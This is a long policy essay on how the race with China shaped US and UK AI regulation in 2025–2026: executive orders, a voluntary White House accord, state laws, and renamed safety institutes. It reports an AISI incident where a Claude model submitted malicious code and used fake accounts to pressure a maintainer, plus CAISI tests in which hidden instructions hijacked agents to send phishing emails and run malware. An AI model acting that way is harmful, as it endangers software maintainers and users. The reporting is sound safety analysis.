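The White House used the race argument most openly against one of its own measures. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, officials drafted an order on the review of frontier models. On 20 May they invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start,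 when some of the guests were already on flights.

When Trump delayed an executive order on AI and cyber threats, he told reporters that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He also mentioned jobs and thought the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*). David Sacks had telephoned him that morning and reportedly passed on the fear of some people in the industry that voluntary reviews would turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also pushed to have the order shelved.

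The blocked draft was mild. Most of it would have required the government to improve its own computer security. Developers could have asked whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model", a category that the National Security Agency would help define with secret tests. They could then have given the government up to 90 days with the model before releasing it to other partners. The text also explicitly ruled out any compulsory licence or permit. That clause anticipated and answered the main objection, but it made no difference because nobody can prove that a future government won't introduce a compulsory scheme.

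Other objections were stronger. A company that took part would release its models later than one that didn't, and the government might not have the staff for the work. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that developers had released six models in a recent three-month period. Officials who chose the "trusted partners" for early access could also favour some firms over others. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede these points but think the security benefits outweigh them. They add that without an agreed process, government access to models would continue through back channels.

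Trump signed a new version on 2 June, this time in private. The opening of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still credited the American lead to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Much of the earlier text survived, but the government's window shrank from 90 days to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some in the industry had wanted 14. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who thought the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who feared that officials would use it to gain control over AI development.

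Little can have changed in China between 21 May and 2 June, so the race argument evidently worked more as a way to bargain over the length of the review than as a veto. It delayed the government by 12 days and cut its time with each model by two-thirds.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress or any published standard.

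The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports much of its case. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Opponents of the May order feared that a written, voluntary process would turn into control over releases. By July the government had much of that control without a public process. The Center doesn't object to the power itself, but it wants Congress to consider letting presidents restrict a dangerous model for a limited time, with public disclosure and court review.

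### The call to slow down

The race argument faced a harder test in September 2026, when the heads of leading laboratories themselves asked for restraint. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei asked rivals to slow down together. Garekar reports that he also argued that one company's voluntary action wouldn't be enough, and that he wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. This plan addressed the usual objection that the United States would be slowing down alone.

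Trump gave several replies, which were not very consistent. Besides his line about winning AI, he called the warnings "a hoax" during a phone call with Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. He also asked why any industry would want rules that would drive it into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". If the danger were a hoax, there would be no need to mention China, because the race argument is for people who accept that a danger may exist and still don't want the rule.

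Sacks told the laboratories to slow down on their own and suggested that they were partly worried about being sued after a damaging cyberattack. Some executives may have that worry, but this doesn't make an attack less likely. His advice also doesn't address Amodei's concern that a company slowing down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Supporters of the race argument make the same point about countries.

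Speaker Johnson agreed with Sacks and rejected an emergency moratorium, though he told NBC that he would call the House back "if we had the solution". Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but they agreed on little. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, pause advanced development and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee with the power to demand evidence. Basu thought a federal consensus almost unimaginable in 2026 and unlikely before 2029, and any bill would have to survive Trump's veto.

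Even Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters on the right had urged the president to make testing of advanced models compulsory.

The claim that China would never cooperate went largely untested. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) notes that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. In early October, despite progress at a summit with Xi, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026). There are good reasons to doubt a Chinese promise, since neither government can easily check what the other country's companies train in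 their data centres, but these are reasons to negotiate about inspection. Trump argues that America can't slow down because China won't, and by declining to discuss it with China he has made that claim hard to disprove.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord gave Trump a signed promise rather than a law or a slowdown. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories.

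webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text, which asks each company to set up four layers of control. On 3 December the companies agreed with the White House on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists.

| Layer | What the company promises | Date agreed in December |
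|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
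| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and oversee repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January |

These are sensible measures, and SB 1047 would have required the outside audit. An auditor with access to a laboratory may find dangers that a disclosure law would never reveal. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei called the accord "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Sacks treated it as complete.

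Nobody can enforce the accord directly. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it "morally binding". Each company hires its own auditor, whose reports go to a committee of the company's board. The accord sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but not for finishing an audit. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet, which does not commit them to doing so.

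The administration can follow up on the accord through its AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Trump also said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The task force can ask companies about their progress and embarrass them if they make none, but the accord gives it no power to fine them.

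The FTC offers an indirect way to enforce the promises. After the Biden White House obtained similar ones in July 2023, Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argued that the commission could hold companies to them. A company that tells the public it has independent audits and then doesn't carry them out may be deceiving its customers, which is illegal even if the original promise was voluntary. The commission would still have to show that the claim was misleading and mattered to customers, and a promise to "aim" at something is hard to break. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman in 2025, is also a vice chair of the task force, so a case against a signatory would be politically awkward.

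SB 53's duties are in some ways lighter than the accord's, because it doesn't require an outside auditor. But SB 53 is a statute, so a company that ignores its published safety framework breaks the law, and the state attorney general can seek a fine without asking the White House.

The accord may have taken some pressure off Congress, since legislators could now point to it. The timing doesn't prove this, because the Senate talks had already stalled by the day of the signing. The accord might even help a future law pass. Once the six companies have auditors and internal standards, they will find it harder to argue that requiring them by law would let China win the race.

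### Attacking the people who take part

In April 2026 Senator Sanders held a panel on AI that included Chinese scholars, and critics attacked it for that. In this kind of attack, the critic argues that because China is the opponent in the race, whatever a Chinese speaker recommends must be good for China. Listeners can then dismiss the advice without asking whether it is sound, and Americans who agree with it look naive or disloyal.

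How much a speaker's nationality should matter depends on the claim. When a Chinese scholar warns that people could lose control of advanced AI, listeners can judge the reasons for themselves, and the heads of American laboratories have given similar ones. Suspicion is fair if the scholar says that Beijing would keep an agreement, because academics in China can't freely contradict their government. But a senator who wants to know whether China would accept limits has to ask somebody Chinese. Attacks on meetings with Chinese scholars make it harder to gather evidence that could weaken the race argument.

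The worry about Chinese influence has some basis. In June 2026 OpenAI reported on China-linked influence operations, which are campaigns that hide who is behind them. Fake accounts are evidence of an attempt to sway the public, but they don't show whether it worked. In its first such report, in May 2024, OpenAI found that covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had gained little extra audience by using its tools.

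Suspicion of a foreign campaign can easily spread to people who have no connection with one. According to the headline of a South China Morning Post report that The Star carried on 1 September, Trump claimed that China is driving Americans' anger at data centres, and residents disagreed. The Straits Times lists local concerns about electricity demand and utility costs, which people can see on their own bills. A foreign campaign could amplify those complaints without having caused them.

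American companies face similar treatment. Critics of the May order dismissed it as something "doomers" wanted, and Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for the president's movement. Since February the Defense Department has fought in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to the Center for American Progress. That dispute began over a military contract, not safety regulation, but it helps the administration present the industry's best-known advocate of a slowdown as a danger to the country.

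### Laws that passed anyway

The race argument has persuaded state legislators less than it has the White House. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, about three months after the Senate rejected the moratorium. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, about a week after Trump's order threatened states with lawsuits. The RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027 and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

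Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require the largest developers to undergo an independent audit every year, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. The bill that Newsom vetoed less than two years before the signing also required a yearly audit.

These laws passed partly because they require less than their opponents feared. Hochul's negotiations cut the maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act from $10 million to $1 million. None of the three laws makes a company get government permission before releasing a model, so the objection that they would slow developers down is weak. The revenue thresholds also protect start-ups, which were the most sympathetic opponents of SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

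Voters don't hold an Illinois state senator responsible for the balance of power with China, and the senator doesn't receive intelligence briefings about it. This is part of why the race argument is weaker in state capitals, which helps explain why its supporters keep trying to move decisions about AI safety rules to Washington.

Bills lapse if they don't pass by the end of a Congress, so the sponsors of the 2026 proposals will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Members are already preparing bills for it. By January, three states will have frontier safety laws in force and the first deadlines of the White House accord will have passed, which will give both sides new evidence.

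### Money, states' rights and dislike of regulation

Industry influence could have produced much of this record even without the argument about China. MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump, received some of its biggest personal donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave it $25 million, according to The Straits Times. The campaign fund that Brockman helped launch chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the White House task force, was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

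Money helps to explain whose calls the president takes. It doesn't explain his decisions very well, because the donors disagreed. The companies whose leaders were flying in for the May ceremony included OpenAI, and Brockman's donation did not stop Trump from calling the industry's warnings a hoax. The industry also lost the vote on the moratorium 99 to 1, after a great deal of lobbying, and Bores's bill became law. (That doesn't show how many other legislators the fund frightened off.)

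Federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, explains the defeat of the moratorium better than any change in views about China. Concern about fifty different sets of rules is also a sincere reason to want a single federal law, and companies would have that concern even if China had no AI industry. But federalism doesn't explain why Trump postponed the order in May, since that order would have taken no power from the states.

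The remaining explanation, which one source gave Frazier and Rozenshtein, is that Trump postponed the order because he "just hates regulation". This fits a lot of the evidence. In January 2025 he told agencies to identify ten rules for repeal for each new one they proposed, in every field from banking to the environment. But it doesn't fit the administration's willingness to intervene in business. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) noted that on the day he postponed the order, the government announced it was taking more equity stakes in technology companies. Within weeks, it was deciding when Anthropic and OpenAI could release their models. Trump seems to dislike fixed rules that would also bind his own officials, and he is much more comfortable with deals he can change.

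He would therefore probably have resisted a binding safety law whatever China was doing, perhaps citing jobs. The race argument may matter more for politicians who have nothing against regulation. Trahan, who wanted to respond to the dangers of AI without hindering innovation, was willing to put her name to a three-year freeze on state laws. Cantwell wants compulsory tests and wants to beat China. The race argument can persuade politicians like these to accept a shorter test, a narrower duty or a longer wait.

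## How safety rules are rewritten as security rules

When officials narrow a safety rule, they often limit it to security. They keep its tests or reports but present them as protection against the country's enemies, and the rule tends to stop covering dangers that no enemy causes. ORF Middle East, a think tank, describes AI safety as mainly about harm that starts inside a system, such as biased training data or a model that doesn't do what its developers intended. AI security means protecting systems from outsiders who want to attack or misuse them. A model that helps strangers write malware is a problem for both, but one that unfairly rejects job applicants is only a safety problem.

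### Biden's order and a law from the Korean War

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told agencies to deal with discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and consumer fraud as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Most of these instructions bound only the government. The order's main requirement for AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to keep the armed forces supplied during the Korean War. The act lets the president demand information from companies in industries that matter to national defence.

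Under the order, a company had to tell the Commerce Department if it was training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, which was more than any known model had needed at the time. It also had to report how it protected the model from theft and how the model had performed in tests for dangerous abilities. The order was aimed at models that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that could escape human control by deceiving people. So from the beginning, the security case included at least one danger that comes from the model itself. Companies did not have to report on bias or job losses.

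Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers because Congress hadn't passed an AI law and the act needed no new vote. Critics in Congress and industry objected that legislators had meant the act for military supplies and shortages, not for overseeing a commercial product. That complaint is fair to the spirit of the law, but the Commerce Department had long used the same power to survey industries such as semiconductors. The act also lets companies ask the government to keep their answers confidential, so the public would have learned little from the reports.

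In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* links that decision to his wish for a lighter touch. Trump could end the federal reporting duty with a signature, whereas opponents of state AI laws needed to win a Senate vote later that year, which they lost 99 to 1. Basing the duty on security had let Biden create it quickly, but did not protect it from a president who thought it was bad for American leadership.

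### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models and explore every risk, from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of people losing control of AI completely. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after the American vice president, JD Vance, mocked "hand-wringing about safety" at an AI summit in Paris.

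The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the harms that stayed in the institute's remit, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's insistence in the same release that its work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, thought it had focused on security from the start, while eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from the original mandate. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned'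 as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that his department was still working on bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. But the institute is the body that can test companies' models before release, so the most useful tests no longer cover bias.

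Kyle's reasons mixed security with competition. He told the committee that AI abilities relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. His statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), also urged democratic countries to keep their "leadership in AI". The government announced an agreement with Anthropic to look for uses of AI in public services on the same day as the renaming. A government that wanted to attract AI companies could keep testing their models if the tests focused on criminals and hostile states.

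The letter ends by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute has acted on this warning. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In October 2026 it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about one of its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks.

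This is safety research, since no criminal or foreign government was behind the model's behaviour. The claim that renaming the institute ended its safety work is therefore wrong. The case is less reassuring about harms such as discrimination, which don't fit under the heading of cybersecurity as easily as a model's attacks on people's software.

### The American institute and its new tasks

The Biden administration announced its AI Safety Institute in the same month as Britain's and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute could not order companies to do anything. In 2024 it issued draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce risks, and worked with the British institute to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

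In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the institute had sent its outside research partners a revised agreement. The new text no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness" and asked partners to reduce "ideological bias" in models. Bias was still a concern, but the term now meant political slant and no longer covered discrimination against job applicants.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The standards were voluntary, so they had never limited anyone. Lutnick told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological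 and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" may exclude dangers such as losing control of an AI system, which nobody can fully demonstrate before it happens.

The centre, which Biden's officials had set up to help make AI safe, also got two tasks that have little to do with safety. It was to assess the state of international competition in AI and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The second task gave it a role in resisting other countries' safety rules.

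| | Stated remit before | Stated remit after | Published work after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's institute, renamed February 2025 | All risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and dangers from the models themselves, but not bias or freedom of speech | Tests of hacking ability, a joint test of a Chinese model, and research on misaligned behaviour |
| American institute, renamed June 2025 | Voluntary guidance and tests covering a broad range of risks | "Demonstrable" security risks, adversaries' AI, international competition and foreign regulation | Mainly comparisons of Chinese models with American ones |

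In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for binding AI rules, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie had a point about the testing. The joint tests of 2024 already dealt mainly with hacking, biology and software engineering, so the official list of harms changed more than the tests did. Carvao's description fits how the centre then used its results.

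### Testing Chinese models in public

The centre's best-known evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates".

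Some of the findings were ordinary safety information that anyone choosing a model for a business would want to know. The testers hid malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on, and agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment. When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

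Other findings read more like a sales comparison. DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American model, and they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The centre did not say how often American models repeat their own government's narratives. The announcement included the American results mainly for comparison, although the American models' 8 percent failure rate on malicious requests would deserve attention in its own right.

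Later evaluations were drier in tone, and some were less flattering to the United States. The centre judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, only a modest improvement on the DeepSeek model it had tested. It put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the overall ability of an American model from the previous December. It also seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models that anyone can download, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The centre was evidently willing to publish results that would displease people who wanted to hear that America dominates.

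The assessment of GLM-5.2 also contains a warning that applies to all open-weight models, including American ones. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the trained model for anyone to run. Whoever runs such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however good they were at the start.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Its examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract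 work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them.

The warning about removal is credible, since replacing Huawei's equipment took years and cost far more than Congress first provided. A Chinese model could also contain a hidden weakness that evaluators miss. But the chairs' remedy depends on where a model comes from. A hospital that replaced a Chinese open-weight model with an American one whose safeguards were just as easy to remove would satisfy the rule but not be much safer from hackers. A limit on the capabilities of all open-weight models would cover both, but it would also bind American developers.

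The evaluators suggest a better basis for a rule. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts testing and standards before restriction in its title. It notes that Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, was cheap and strong at coding but lacked guardrails. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models, thought excellent open models should be used.

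### Testing American models in private

The government also examines American developers. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had by then carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and the companies supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that the agreements allow tests in classified settings. American developers therefore probably get closer scrutiny than Chinese ones, but the public hears less about it.

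The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of AI's hacking ability. It left the head of the National Security Agency to decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. In response to reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

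Budd praised the National Security Agency's expertise and wanted it to work alongside the centre. He also appealed to competition, which officials more often do to oppose safety work. He argued that open results help American researchers and let companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. In July the centre published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If the reported order to stop was ever in force, it either ended quickly or did not cover tests of Chinese models.

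Officials had declined to publish the framework for voluntary testing of American models, and the most detailed complaint about this secrecy comes from a libertarian opponent of regulation. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, points out that outsiders would not know which companies the framework covers, what testers look for or who gets early access to a model. They could not tell whether an approval or a refusal reflected a sound test or a company's connections in the White House. A test result that explains how to break into a bank should stay secret, but Londoño sees no such reason to hide the definition of a covered model. The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion about encryption in 1996, after most of its committee had heard the classified evidence.

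The government can also act publicly against an American developer. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't run a public service on those terms. It took both models offline and objected to how the government had handled the matter, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*.

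Lutnick withdrew the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The government had in effect recalled a product until its maker fixed it, as a safety regulator would, but it had no published standard to apply.

### When a company's limits became the security risk

While Commerce officials worried that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak, the Defense Department was in court because it found the company's limits too strict. Early in 2026 the department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). When neither side gave way, the department labelled the company a supply-chain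 risk, and the administration planned to end the government's dealings with it.

Congress created the supply chain risk label to keep sabotaged products out of government systems. The Pentagon applied it to Anthropic under two separate laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Anthropic challenged the first designation before a district judge in San Francisco. The challenge to the second had to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, where the company filed its petition on 9 March (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Two courts therefore ruled on nearly the same dispute.

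Judge Rita Lin blocked the first label on 26 March. As NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports, she found that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that the department had not shown why a company that insists on limits would be likely to commit sabotage.

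Her final ruling, on 27 August, made the block permanent. She held that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She did not require the military to use Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the department may reject Anthropic's terms and hire another company, but may not punish Anthropic by ordering other agencies to cut ties or forbidding its own contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

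The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the second label, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). In September it upheld the label with one judge dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman took the central point to be that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations (*Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, 2026).

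A commander can't plan around software whose maker might object halfway through a mission, and many people would prefer elected officials to decide how the armed forces fight. These are serious reasons to buy from another company, which Lin's ruling allowed, but not to apply the label. Anthropic had stated its two conditions openly before the department agreed to them, and the label puts an open condition in the same category as a hidden back door. A developer that wants government business now has a reason to avoid setting such limits, or at least defending them in public.

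Anthropic's limits were also a weak form of protection, because a company can drop its own rules whenever it likes. Congress could resolve this by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would bind Anthropic's competitors too, and no contracting officer could treat following them as disloyalty.

### Whether security measures protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the best case for accepting the security version of a safety rule. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen might require developers to limit what their models will explain about biology, or tighten checks on orders for custom DNA. Even if its aim is entirely selfish, other countries become safer too, because pathogens cross borders. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also think a national measure is a more practical first step than a treaty, because a government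 already has officials who can carry it out.

The June action against Anthropic fits this argument, since hackers could have used the models against people in any country. So does the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, run just before Moonshot planned to release the model for download. The model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The simulated network had no defenders, which made it an easier target than a defended one, but security staff anywhere in the world can still use the result. The argument works only for dangers that countries share, and only if governments don't keep the findings to themselves.

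Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that security use makes AI less safe. They start from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the formal study of risk. Starr thought experts should estimate a danger and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers still work towards limits of this kind. The strictest grade in one common standard allows a safety system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

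Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies use the vocabulary of safety engineering without its limits. In engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. They object that AI laboratories apply the term to general claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying how likely a catastrophe may be. Companies and officials then use the race with China to argue that the armed forces must adopt AI quickly. General tests of what a model can do replace tests of the weapon or planning system that contains it. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a specific aircraft design for specific conditions.

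Their history helps counter the race argument, because Americans debated strict limits for civilian nuclear power during an arms race with the Soviet Union. But it makes the period look better than it was, because the weapons plants worked in secret and under much looser supervision. In 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine, and its neighbours learned of it only in the 1980s. Hanford is better evidence for their worry about secrecy than the civilian reactors are.

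They are less convincing when they treat dangerous capabilities as speculative. A model that anyone can download and that can sometimes take over a simulated network is a measurable danger, and general tests are a reasonable way to find it. But a commander can learn almost nothing from such tests about whether the same model will identify the right target. Officials who need evidence about targeting may accept the general results instead, particularly when both the company and the military can keep the details secret. Starr's division of labour is also a problem for Anthropic's side of the dispute with the Pentagon. If technologists shouldn't decide how much risk the public accepts, a company is poorly placed to write rules on autonomous weapons, even cautious ones.

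*The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* describes another way security has entered Europe's AI rules. The European Commission left military AI out of its 2021 proposal, partly because it has few powers over defence, but security concerns still came in through exceptions that would let police use facial recognition in public places and through American pressure to treat AI policy as part of an alliance against China. The study also predicts that Europe will lose influence, since the size of its market counts for less when countries bargain over military strength.

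The final AI Act of 2024 confirms part of this. It exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it lets police use live facial recognition for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. But it also has rules against discrimination in systems that employers and banks use. The British and American institutes narrowed their work to security, while European legislators kept a broad safety law with exceptions for security agencies. Those exceptions leave job applicants better protected than people whom the police or the army watch.

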